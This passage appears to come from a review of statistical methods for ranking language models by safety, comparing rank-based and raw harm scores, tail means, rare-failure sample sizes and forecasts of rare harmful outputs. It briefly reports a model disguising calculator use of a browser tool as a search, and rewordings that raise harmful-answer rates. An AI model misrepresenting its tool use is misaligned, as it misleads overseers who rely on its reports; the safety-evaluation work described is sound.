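They checked their rankings against one based on ChatGPT's judgements, using Kendall's tau, which is the share of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the methods based on tail means, tau was between 0.70 and 0.75. The published ranks allow a direct comparison with the other methods, taking the second-order ranking of the ChatGPT scores as the reference:

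| Method applied to the combined scores | Flan-T5's place | Pairs in the same order as the reference | Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 6 | 50 of 66 | 0.52 |
| First-order dominance | 11 | 57 of 66 | 0.73 |
| Second-order dominance | 12 | 57 of 66 | 0.73 |

First-order dominance agrees with the reference as well as second-order dominance does, so the improvement over the win rate doesn't depend on using tail means. It may come from measuring the gaps between distributions instead of counting wins. Removing Flan-T5 also shrinks the lead of second-order dominance over the win rate from seven pairs to three.

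The ChatGPT scores can't show whether a method detects severe failures, because they are relative too. For each pair of answers to an instruction, ChatGPT labelled one as better, or both as equally good or equally bad. An answer gained two points for each win and lost two for each loss. Both kinds of tie counted as zero, which discarded the only information about whether the answers were good or bad in themselves. An answer that lost all 11 of its comparisons scored −22, whether it was slightly worse than the others or told the user to drink bleach.

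The task also had little to do with severe harm. The eight metrics measured how closely answers matched the expected ones, so Flan-T5's low tail mean shows that many of its answers matched poorly. An answer with dangerous advice could score well if most of its wording matched. The experiment is good evidence that a win rate can overrate an unreliable model, but it doesn't test whether the method finds rare severe failures.

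A follow-up from the same research group, *Multivariate Stochastic Dominance via Optimal Transport and Applications to Models Benchmarking* (Rioux, Nitsure and colleagues, 2024), addresses a different weakness. Combining metrics one at a time ignores how they depend on each other, so if two metrics detect the same fault, the geometric mean counts it twice. The paper's alternative compares all the metrics together. Model X dominates model Y if their outputs can be paired so that X's output is at least as good as Y's on every metric in every pair. On the same instruction data, with nine metrics, this method agreed more closely with the ChatGPT ranking than the geometric mean did.

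The original paper had tried another way to account for dependence, which scores each answer by the share of the pool that is worse on every metric. An answer that is worst on one metric scores 0, however good it is on the rest. But few answers are worse than another on all eight metrics. If the metrics were unrelated, an answer at the median on all eight would beat only about 0.4% of the pool on every metric, so even ordinary answers cluster near 0. The method also took 1.5 hours on 5,000 samples, compared with 0.87 seconds for the geometric mean.

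### Toxicity rankings

The team's toxicity experiment on five open models is closer to a safety test. Its six metrics included insults, threats and identity attacks, and higher scores meant less toxic text. On the combined set of toxic and harmless prompts, first- and second-order dominance ranked the models identically, with MosaicML's MPT 30B least toxic and Llama 2 70B most toxic. When the team used the combined CDF scores to rank the models separately on each set of prompts, the two kinds of dominance differed only in the order of Llama 2 7B and 13B on toxic prompts.

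An evaluator would expect this if some models were more toxic throughout their range, because first-order dominance always implies second-order dominance. In that case a tail summary adds little.

The choice of which text to score mattered more than the type of dominance. On toxic prompts, Llama 2 70B ranked fourth when the software rated only the completion, and first when it rated the prompt and completion together. MPT 30B fell from first to fourth. An evaluator choosing between these models would need to decide which text to score before considering the type of dominance.

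The experiment does show why tail means measure risk better than the standard deviation. For identity attacks in completions of harmless prompts, subtracting the standard deviation from the mean ranked Llama 2 7B ahead of MPT 30B, while second-order dominance ranked MPT first. The standard deviation also penalises a model for unusually good outputs and summarises scores poorly when the bad tail is long.

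### The same test on raw and CDF scores

The earlier example of one catastrophic run in a thousand is a harder test of the approach. Model A has a harm score of 1.1 on all 1,000 runs, while model B scores 1.0 on 999 runs and 10,000 on one. Subtracting each harm CDF score from 1 makes higher scores better, as in the IBM method. Each of A's runs then scores 0.2505, each of B's ordinary runs scores 0.75025, and B's catastrophic run scores 0.00025.

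| Average of each model's worst runs | A, reversed CDF score | B, reversed CDF score | A, raw harm | B, raw harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst run | 0.2505 | 0.00025 | 1.1 | 10,000 |
| Two worst runs | 0.2505 | 0.375 | 1.1 | 5,000.5 |
| All 1,000 runs | 0.2505 | 0.7495 | 1.1 | 11.0 |

On the raw scale, A is safer at every level, so it has second-order dominance. On the CDF scale, A is ahead only on the worst run, and B overtakes it once the tail includes a second run. Neither model strictly dominates on this scale, but B's violation ratio is less than one billionth, so the IBM method would strongly favour B. Replacing the average with a tail comparison therefore hasn't helped on CDF scores.

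Strict first-order dominance on a single metric is the same for raw and CDF scores, because it depends only on order and the CDF transform preserves order. Here neither model first-order dominates the other on either scale. Second-order dominance averages scores, so stretching or squeezing the scale can change the result.

An evaluator could still use the CDF scores to find models that do unusually badly more often than others, by counting each model's outputs among the worst in the pool. In a pool of 60,000 outputs from 12 models, the worst 0.1% contains 60 outputs, or five per model if all are equally prone to them. If one model produced 40 of the 60, it would have eight times its expected share.

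### Rank tests for a few extreme cases

In 1988, William Conover and David Salsburg worked out which ranks best detect a treatment that greatly helps only a few patients. Their reasoning also applies to safety tests, where higher scores mean more harm.

Suppose a small share π of a model's runs go badly wrong, and the harm in those runs has the same distribution as the largest of a ordinary runs, where a is a number such as 5. If ordinary harm has the CDF F, the largest of a independent runs has the CDF F^a, because all a of them must fall below a given level. The model's scores then have the CDF

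(1 − π) × F(x) + π × F(x)^a

For small π, the most powerful rank test gives a run with CDF score u a weight proportional to u^(a−1). With a = 5, the weight is 0.06 for a run at the median, 0.66 for a run at the 90th percentile and 1 for the worst run. Ordinary ranks would give these runs weights of 0.5, 0.9 and 1, so the new weights make the test depend much more on the most harmful runs.

Paul Rosenbaum's 2007 paper on uncommon but dramatic responses uses similar ranks that are easier to interpret. A run's score is the number of possible groups of m runs in which it is the worst. The sum of a model's scores is the number of groups in which that model has the worst run. With m = 2 this is an ordinary rank test, and a larger m gives more weight to extreme runs.

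The pool for models A and B contains 2,000 runs. In random groups of ten, B has the worst run only about 0.6% of the time, mostly when the group includes B's catastrophic run. A group of 1,000 has a 50% chance of including that run, so the models look equally bad at that size. B looks worse only when the groups are larger than half the pool.

By then the test comes close to comparing the two models' worst single runs. One run that a judge misread could decide the result, so the test no longer has the resistance to errors that made ranks attractive.

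### Finding unusual runs to read

An evaluator can also use CDF scores to choose which transcripts to read. *ECOD* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for finding outliers in data with many measurements per case. The method calculates, for each measurement, the share of cases at least as extreme as the one being scored, then adds up the negative logarithms of these shares, as in Fisher's method. A higher total means a more unusual case.

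Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 runs with four measures of harm, such as files deleted and money spent. One run is the worst on a single measure and the least harmful on the other three. Counting only the harmful tails, its score is

ln 10,000 + 0 + 0 + 0 ≈ 9.21

A run at the edge of the worst tenth on all four measures scores 4 × ln 10, which is also 9.21. The evaluator would put both runs near the top of the reading list, which seems reasonable since either could be a serious failure. The evaluator can then learn from the transcript how much worse the first run is than the next-worst one, which the score can't show.

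ECOD normally checks both ends of each scale for outliers, so it can flag a run for being unusually harmless. A safety evaluator who knows which end is harmful should use only that end. ECOD also shows how much each measurement contributed to the result. For one malignant sample in a breast cancer dataset, three of nine cell features stood out, including uneven cell size, so a doctor would know where to look.

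Li and colleagues tested ECOD against 11 other methods on 30 datasets, and it had the best average accuracy. ECOD treats the measurements as independent, so several measures of the same fault can inflate a score. It also performed worse on datasets where the outliers weren't extreme on any single measurement. It might therefore miss a run that combined two individually ordinary actions, such as reading a password file and sending an email.

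### Tail summaries without CDF scores

Several newer methods apply tail summaries to raw harm scores, not CDF scores. They help show how much changing the summary can achieve by itself.

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, had three language models judge 11 models' answers to 901 socially sensitive prompts for bias, unfairness, ethical problems and unreliable information. They converted each harm score h, between 0 and 1, to −ln(1 − h), which spreads out the scores near 1. They then summed the four results for each answer and compared models by their mean total on the worst 5% of prompts.

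For these models and prompts, ranking by this tail mean instead of the ordinary mean changed the order of only one pair of models out of 55. Gemini 1.5 Pro had a slightly worse ordinary mean than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (0.46 against 0.45) but a better tail mean (3.50 against 3.78). Abhishek and colleagues report that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail, but in their summary table, every pair that differs at least twofold in the tail mean also differs at least 2.8-fold in the ordinary mean.

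Switching to the tail mean sometimes can't change the ranking. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that when imperfect results are rarer than the chosen tail level, the tail mean moves exactly with the ordinary mean. Suppose a model fails on 100 of 10,000 runs and does no harm on the rest. The worst 5% of runs includes all 100 failures and 400 harmless runs, so the tail mean is the total harm divided by 500, or 20 times the ordinary mean. The same holds for any model that fails on fewer than 5% of its runs, so both summaries rank such models in the same order. To get a different order, the evaluator needs a tail smaller than the failure rate.

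Developers can also use these comparisons in training. Safe RLHF, a standard approach, trains a model to give helpful answers while keeping the average of a learned harm score below a limit. In *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) replace this limit with one inspired by first-order dominance. They compare each quantile of the new model's harm scores with the same quantile for a reference model, add up the improvements, and require the total to exceed a set amount. In their tests, models trained this way gave less harmful answers than models trained with Safe RLHF and remained competitive on helpfulness.

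But the total counts only improvements, so it can miss a tail that gets worse. Suppose the reference model has a cost of 1 on every run, and the new model has a cost of 0.5 on 99% of runs and 100 on the rest. The improvements add up to 0.99 × 0.5 = 0.495, and the 1% of runs that are much worse subtract nothing. The new model would pass any requirement up to 0.495, although its average cost has risen from 1 to about 1.5. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the total doesn't certify dominance, and they offer a version that weights the quantiles. With all the weight on the worst 1%, the new model's improvement would be zero and it would fail.

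*Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* sets a direct limit on the tail mean of human scores, which doesn't require a comparison with other models. In the paper's 2025 experiments, the method kept the tail mean at the target level more efficiently than two alternatives.

Ranks can also help evaluators find severe failures, which they then measure in raw units. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model's response exceeds a fixed severity threshold, such as a number of generated tokens. Its method, RARETRAP, starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most severe responses, and searches among similar prompts for worse ones. It repeats this until some responses pass the threshold.

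Suppose the evaluator keeps the worst tenth at each of three stages, and a fifth of the final set passes the threshold. The estimated probability is then

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002

or one prompt in 5,000. The search needs only the order of the responses to decide which prompts to keep, but the threshold is in raw units, so the result has a meaning that doesn't depend on the other responses. Eshra and colleagues obtained estimates with as few as 200 evaluations. They tested models for overlong and repetitive output, which wastes computing power but is much less serious than the failures in Anthropic's incident reports. Their prompts are also artificial sequences of tokens, so the estimates allow comparisons between models but don't show how often real users would see such failures.

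## The case that small tests, not the scale, hide rare failures

Often the evaluator's data doesn't contain the severe failure, though the positions so far assume it does. A failure that happens once in a million runs has about a 1% chance of appearing in a test of 10,000 runs, and if it doesn't appear, neither raw scores nor ranks can show it. On this view, the dispute about scales distracts from the size of the test. The arithmetic is correct, but the choice of scale still matters, because a leading method for forecasting failures that didn't appear in a test works only on raw scores.

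### How often a rare failure appears in a test

If a model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n runs is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Failure rate | Chance of appearing in 1,000 runs | In 10,000 runs | In 1 million runs | Runs needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 63% | over 99.9% | 30,000 |
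| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 1% | 63% | 3 million |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 0.01% | 1% | 300 million |

Raw averages can also miss rare failures when a test is too small. In the earlier example of expected harm, a severe failure in one run out of 10,000 raised the true mean from 1 to about 11. A test of 10,000 such runs has a 37% chance of containing no severe failure, which gives a raw average of exactly 1. Another 37% of tests contain one severe failure and give the correct average of about 11. The remaining 26% contain two or more and give an average of 21 or higher. An evaluator who followed all the recommendations of the critics of ranks would therefore still get a badly wrong figure in 63% of tests.

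A test with no failures still limits how common failures can plausibly be. If each run fails independently with probability p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3. So after zero failures in n runs, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure.

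For 10,000 clean runs, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.03%. If users then start a million runs a day, the test result is consistent with anything from no failures to 300 a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that events that are almost impossible to observe in testing will happen with some regularity once the public uses a model.

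### What a clean test can establish

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how large a clean test must be to count as evidence of safety. The calculation compares two hypotheses about a model. Under one, it produces harmful output at an unacceptable rate p. Under the other, the rate is a lower one, rp, where r is a fraction such as one half. A clean test of n prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the higher rate by

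Λ₀ = [(1 − p) ÷ (1 − rp)]ⁿ

A Λ₀ of 0.1 would make the higher rate ten times less likely relative to the lower one, and a Λ₀ of 1 would mean that the test had taught the evaluator nothing. To bring Λ₀ down to a chosen threshold τ, the evaluator needs roughly

n ≈ −ln τ ÷ (p(1 − r))

With r = 0.5 and τ = 0.1, this comes to 458 prompts when the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100, 46,049 when it is 1 in 10,000, and about 4.6 million when it is 1 in a million. Kaur assumes that a developer could feasibly run at most 100,000 prompts, and finds that a clean test of that size can't halve the odds if the rate is below about 1 in 72,000.

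Eight widely used test suites have up to 2,100 prompts each. Seven are large enough to keep the chance of a falsely clean result below 5% for a harm that occurs on 1% of prompts. But if a harm occurs on one prompt in 1,000, a model has a 59% chance of passing AdvBench, a set of 520 adversarial prompts, without a failure. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular catastrophic harm is this rare, because nobody has good estimates of those rates.

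The paper's best support for blaming small tests is the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. It implies that relabelling, aggregating or reformatting the results of finished runs cannot add evidence. An evaluator who switches from percentiles to raw averages after a test with no failures therefore learns nothing new about them.

Although the theorem shows that rescoring can't add evidence, rescoring can easily destroy it. Kaur's own formula requires a count of harmful outputs, which an evaluator gets by setting a threshold on the raw scale. When an evaluator ranks each test's runs only against one another, the worst run always scores 1, even if it did no harm. A reader who has only those scores can't tell whether the test produced any harmful outputs, so they can't apply the rule of three (3/n) or any of the sample sizes above.

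Normalisation loses the most information in the few tests that do catch a failure. With 520 prompts and an unacceptable rate of 1 in 100,000, a clean test multiplies the odds that the model's failure rate is unacceptable by 0.997, while a test with one failure multiplies them by almost 2. Measured in bits (the base-2 logarithm of the multiplier), the test with one failure is 266 times as informative. Yet that failure can move a mean CDF score by at most 1/520.

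These sample sizes assume that the prompts are approximately independent. Benchmark authors often write many prompts from one template, and responses to those prompts tend to succeed or fail together. The usual correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. Suppose a test of 10,000 runs consists of 400 tasks with 25 runs each. With ρ = 0.1 the divisor is 3.4, so the test gives only about as much information as 2,900 independent runs, and the upper limit on the failure rate after zero failures rises from 0.03% to about 0.1%. Kaur calls this correction rough and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

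The test prompts must also resemble what users will send. Without a further assumption, a test that finds no failures bounds the failure rate only on prompts like its own. When Kaur compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real user queries, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The comparison didn't cover prompts written by real attackers, which the benchmark prompts may still resemble.

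Besides adding prompts, developers can look for rare failures by red-teaming, in which experts adapt each attack to the model's last response. Suppose a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to lower the odds as much for a harm that occurs at a rate of 1 in 1,000. The 90% and 10% are illustrative, and developers seldom measure either rate for their own campaigns. If a campaign also succeeded against 90% of safe models, its failure wouldn't change the odds.

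### Larger samples and better searches

Developers have begun to run much larger tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes testing an unreleased model on recent conversations. The software removes the old model's last response, generates a replacement with the new model and checks it for misbehaviour. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, but the company doesn't expect it to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations would have about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million.

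A larger sample from the same simulation would not have corrected most of the error in the study's worst forecast, though. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would use a browser tool as a calculator, while presenting this as a search, in 1.7 of every 100,000 turns. The real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated environment and the real one.

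Another way to enlarge a test is to send the same prompt many times. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five open models 313 harmful requests, with no attempt to trick them. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, always choosing its most likely next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. Over 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74%. It looked safer than Qwen2.5 7B with few samples per request, but less safe after 1,000. That reversal came from sampling each request more often and involved no normalisation.

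Since 10,000 answers per request is expensive, Angell and colleagues also used importance sampling. They altered each model's internal activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and corrected for the change:

estimated probability of harm = average of h(x) × P(x) ÷ Q(x)

Here h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise, P(x) is the probability that the original model gives that answer, and Q(x) is the probability that the unsafe version does. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a given harmful answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. The estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, and because h(x) is either 0 or 1, it measures how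 often harm occurs but not how bad it is.

Even such searches can miss far rarer failures. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, report that for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion, methods that search for triggering inputs often find none and estimate the probability as zero. They avoided this problem on small models by searching the models' internal activations instead of the text.

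### Forecasting failures that the test didn't contain

A test can provide evidence about a failure even if the failure never occurs in the test. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100, a single refusal doesn't distinguish it from a model that always refuses, but its 1% chance of complying can still be measured. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025), a paper mainly from Anthropic, uses such small probabilities to forecast what will happen with far more queries than the test included.

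They first estimate each query's elicitation probability, p, which is the probability that the model responds to it with the behaviour in question. Then they convert p to a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Higher scores still mean more risk, and the conversion puts probabilities that differ by many orders of magnitude on a manageable scale. The method takes the ten highest scores in the test and fits a straight line:

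log S(ψ) = aψ + b

where S(ψ) is the share of queries scoring above ψ. For the i-th highest of m queries, the share is set at i/(m + 1). Extending the line to a share of 1/n gives the forecast for the riskiest of n queries, ψ = −(log n + b) ÷ a, which converts back to a probability through p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

Suppose a test of 999 queries gives a tenth-highest score of −2.0 and a highest score of −1.5, with the others on the line between them. The score rises by 0.5 each time queries become ten times rarer:

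| Share of queries at or above this score | ψ | Elicitation probability | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | Test |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | Test |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | Forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | Forecast |

No query in the test produced the behaviour more than about once in 90 attempts. Among 100,000 queries, the evaluator should expect one that produces it about once in five attempts.

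Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, provides the reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution. In one, the Gumbel distribution, the share of values above ψ shrinks exponentially when ψ is large, so its logarithm falls along a straight line. Jones and colleagues chose the Gumbel type partly by analogy with how regularly language models improve with more training. This reasoning motivates the method but doesn't prove that it works, so the case for it depends on its track record.

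To test it, they generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In most experiments p was the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which takes little computation to calculate. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low, which is the worse kind of error for safety, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a log-normal distribution to −log p for all the queries.

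The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, or a factor of about 3,000.

The method can reveal danger even when no single query has a high probability of producing a harmful response. If each query draws one response, the chance of at least one harmful response is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). With 10,000 queries that each have a probability of 1 in 10,000, that chance is 63%. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the log-normal method.

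### Why CDF scores can't support a forecast

Suppose the evaluator ranked each model's queries against one another and kept only the CDF scores. Under the convention above, the i-th highest of m queries scores 1 − i/(m + 1). (The ordinary CDF would give the top query a 1, for which ψ is infinite.) The ten highest of 999 queries therefore score 0.990, 0.991 and so on up to 0.999 for every model, whatever the elicitation probabilities were.

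Applying the same conversion to these scores gives, since −log(1 − x) is close to x when x is small,

ψᵢ ≈ −log(i/(m + 1))

The method also sets S to i/(m + 1), so the line is log S = −ψ, with slope −1 and intercept 0 whether the model is harmless or dangerous. For n queries, the line gives ψ = log n, which converts back to e^(−1/n), or about 1 − 1/n. The method therefore forecasts that one query in n will rank in the top 1/n, which is true of any model by the definition of a rank.

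A better forecasting method wouldn't help if it used only the CDF scores. Suppose two models are each tested on 999 queries, and the highest elicitation probability is 1.1% for one and one in a billion for the other. If neither model has tied probabilities, their lists of CDF scores are identical, so any method that uses only those lists must give both models the same forecast.

Ranking the models in one pool restores some information, because the evaluator can see which model has more of the riskiest queries. It still can't produce a forecast in raw units. Cubing every elicitation probability in the pool changes none of the CDF scores, but it turns a probability of 1 in 100 into 1 in a million. (Estimates of a tail index need raw magnitudes for the same reason.)

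An evaluator can avoid the problem by storing eleven numbers for each model, the ten highest raw scores and the number of queries. If tests are too small to contain the worst failures, there is an especially strong reason to keep the raw scores, because near misses are a test's main evidence about failures it didn't contain.

The raw scores also have to record near misses. A query with no failures in 100 attempts has an estimated probability of 0 and a ψ of minus infinity, which no line can pass through. When Jones and colleagues estimated probabilities by repeated sampling, they raised the number of samples from 100 to 500 on topics where fewer than ten queries had produced any failure. Their forecasts concern the probability of a behaviour chosen in advance, so an evaluator still has to judge separately how much harm that behaviour would do.

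### When a kind of input is missing from the test

The forecast also assumes that the riskiest queries after release continue the pattern of the riskiest queries in the test. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) found that this assumption often fails. The study used real user prompts marked as toxic in a dataset, and based the risk score on the probability that a model's response begins with an offensive word. The forecasts were too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. At the number of prompts where each model's forecast did worst, the true highest probability was typically between 5 and 246 times the forecast, with no consistent trend by model size.

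These forecasts used 44 prompts each, fewer than in any of Jones and colleagues' tests, and at some deployment sizes they weren't too low. In a separate analysis of a similar score for one small model, forecasts from 1,000 prompts were too low on average, while those from 5,000 and 25,000 were too high.

Schwarzer and Niekum trace the forecasting errors to several sources. One is noise in the ten highest scores, which usually makes the fitted line too steep and the forecast too high. That fits Jones and colleagues' finding that only 34% of their forecasts were too low. Another is curvature in the tail, which makes a straight-line forecast too high or too low. The error most likely to hide a severe failure occurs when the test lacks a rare kind of input.

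Suppose one query in 10,000 uses an unusual trick that draws out the harmful behaviour 90% of the time. A test of 999 queries has about a 90% chance of including no such query. If it includes none, and the other queries follow the pattern in the table above, the evaluator forecasts a highest probability of 19% among 100,000 queries. But about ten of those queries will use the trick, so the true highest probability is 90%. A model that resisted the trick completely could have the same test results. No forecasting method could then tell the two models apart without other information, whether it used raw scores or ranks.

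Even a simple rewording can make a harmful answer much more likely. Angell and colleagues had another language model reword harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. Llama 3.1 8B had an estimated probability of about 1 in 8 million of giving a harmful answer to a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 28% when the wording was "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances". A test that included only the first wording would have made the risk look negligible.

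Schwarzer and Niekum address the problem by changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a large collection of tasks at random into a small set that stands in for the test and a larger one that stands in for deployment. They use the small set to forecast the highest risk scores in the larger one, and train the model to reduce the forecast error. To stop the model from becoming predictably dangerous, they block any training signal that would raise a task's risk score.

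They tried this in a game where a language model must keep a password secret and in a simulated grid where an agent must avoid traps. On new tasks, the squared forecast error fell by a factor of about 60 in the game and 14 in the grid, which means the typical error shrank by factors of about 8 and 4. In the game, training the model to lower its risk scores reduced the squared error by a factor of less than 6. In the grid, training the agent directly for better performance reduced it by a factor of 15, as well as the new method did.

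Schwarzer and Niekum built both tests so that the original forecast would usually miss a rare, dangerous kind of task, which favoured the remedy. Their first attempt on real toxic prompts ruined the models, and most of the replies consisted of asterisks. A gentler version of the training let the models answer normally, but it reduced the squared error only 3.2-fold on those prompts and 4.4-fold in a harder version of the password game.

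The training also needs risk scores for a collection of tasks as large as the deployment it imitates. A developer with such a collection can teach the model to behave predictably on the rare kinds of input in it, then use much smaller tests to make forecasts for new sets of similar tasks. Kinds of input that nobody has collected will be missing from both the training tasks and the test.

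## Do safety scores measure severity or only order it?

Much of the dispute about ranks depends on what a raw score means. An evaluator who converts harm scores to ranks loses nothing if an 8 means only "worse than a 4". But if the score measures an amount of damage, ranking discards the size of a severe failure, which is what matters most about it. Most safety benchmarks don't measure amounts of harm, which weakens the case against ranks. However, some harm scales have levels with a fixed meaning, such as "lethal", and ranking discards that meaning even when nobody knows how far apart the levels are.

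### What an average assumes

A scale is ordinal if only the order of its values has meaning. A conclusion drawn from ordinal scores is safe only if it holds after every strictly increasing transformation, such as squaring positive scores or taking their logarithms. Win rates and the choice of worst run don't change under these transformations, but a comparison of averages may. Comparing averages requires an interval scale, on which equal gaps between scores represent equal differences in harm. Saying that one model does ten times as much harm as another requires a ratio scale, which also has a true zero. Money lost is on a ratio scale, but a judge's marks from 1 to 10 may be only ordinal.

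Some scales fall between measuring severity and only ordering it. MIT FutureTech's *severity likelihood heatmap* shows experts' estimates of how likely each of five levels of harm is for 24 AI risks. Level 2 covers financial losses from $10,000 to $1 million, level 3 goes up to $100 million, and level 4 up to $10 billion. Each of these levels covers losses 100 times as large as the one below, so the numbers 2, 3 and 4 behave like logarithms of the losses.

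Suppose one model causes two losses at level 3, while another causes one at level 2 and one at level 4. Both average 3. If each loss is at the midpoint of its level on a logarithmic scale ($100,000 for level 2, $10 million for level 3 and $1 billion for level 4), the first model's losses total $20 million and the second's about $1 billion. Averaging the levels hides the severe failure even without any ranking.

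An evaluator can fix this by converting levels to dollars before averaging, but the result will be rough. The scale has no level for losses between $10 billion and $100 billion, and level 4 for physical harm ranges from about 100 deaths to a million.

### How benchmarks record severity

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks and finds that 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on the proportion of outcomes that pass or fail. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels, for example by citing earlier research or an industry standard. The other 22 base the levels on their authors' judgement or a language model's labels, or give no reason. The team coded the benchmarks by hand and treats the exact counts as indicative.

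A pass–fail score doesn't show how severe a failure was, even before anyone normalises it, so defenders of relative scores can fairly say that ranking does little further damage to such benchmarks. The critics' concern about severity still applies, but they should direct it at the raw score.

Yu and colleagues suggest making failure rates more realistic by multiplying them by how often real users make each kind of request. Their example uses Claude 3 Haiku's refusal rates and a collection of real chatbot conversations:

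| Category | Failure rate | Share of real queries | Failures per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 2.2% | 0.05% | 11 |
| Hate and toxicity | 4.9% | 0.14% | 69 |
| Violence and extremism | 19.4% | 0.79% | 1,530 |
| Sexual content | 15.2% | 5.93% | 9,010 |

The last column is recomputed as the product of the other two, because the published table gives the equivalent of 11,500 for violence and 1,200 for sexual content, which don't match the products of its own factors. With the corrected products, sexual content has the most expected failures, not violence. The failure rates differ by a factor of nine and the expected failures by a factor of about 800. These counts still don't measure severity, and a developer might reasonably consider one self-harm failure worse than 800 failures involving sexual content.

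Benchmarks that grade severity sometimes average the grades. *MME-Safety* (2026), which tests models on images and text, used GPT-4o to score the harm of each request from 0 to 10. Scores of 1 to 3 mean minor, reversible harm, 4 to 6 mean irreversible but non-lethal harm, and 7 to 10 mean lethal or catastrophic harm. One of its metrics is average harm severity. A request scoring 1 and another scoring 9 average 5, the same as two requests for irreversible but non-lethal harm that each score 5. That average makes sense only if each step between scores is the same increase in harm, and the descriptions give no reason to think so.

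*Medical Fine-Tuning Reshapes, Not Reduces, Patient-Facing AI Risk* (2026) avoids this assumption. Its scale for medical answers runs from 0 to 5, with written examples. Telling a patient to stop taking insulin scores 5, and suggesting a saline rinse scores 1. An answer's overall risk is its highest score in any category, because severity is "ordinal, not additive".

Under this rule, one dangerous sentence can determine the result, and the evaluator doesn't have to assume anything about the distance between levels. An evaluator can also report how many answers reach each level, such as three in 1,000 at level 5. CDF scores lose these counts if the evaluator ranks each model's answers separately, so ranking can discard important information even if severity is only ordinal.

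### How far to trust a judge's marks

Judges also differ in strictness. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (Khan and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) applied the scoring methods of five safety benchmarks to the same answers from 13 open models. On one set of prompts, four of the methods labelled between 12% and 45% of answers unsafe. The fifth, which treats almost any answer as unsafe, labelled 97%. Changing the scoring method typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 against 0.099), but with only 13 models this evidence is suggestive.

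Ranking the models removes differences in strictness between scoring methods, which supports the defenders of ranking. With the fifth scoring method excluded, Gemma 2 always ranked among the three safest models, and two models modified to stop refusing requests always ranked among the four least safe. Ranks were less reliable in the middle of the list, where the rank of one model trained on financial text varied across nine places.

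Evaluators can correct for strict judges without using ranks. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) recommends the many-facet Rasch model, which predicts how often a judge gives each mark. In this model, where higher marks are better,

ln(P(mark k) ÷ P(mark k − 1)) = θ − δ − α − τₖ

where θ is the AI model's ability, δ the difficulty of the task, α the judge's strictness and τₖ the extra difficulty of reaching mark k. The steps τₖ need not be equal, so the evaluator doesn't have to assume that marks are evenly spaced.

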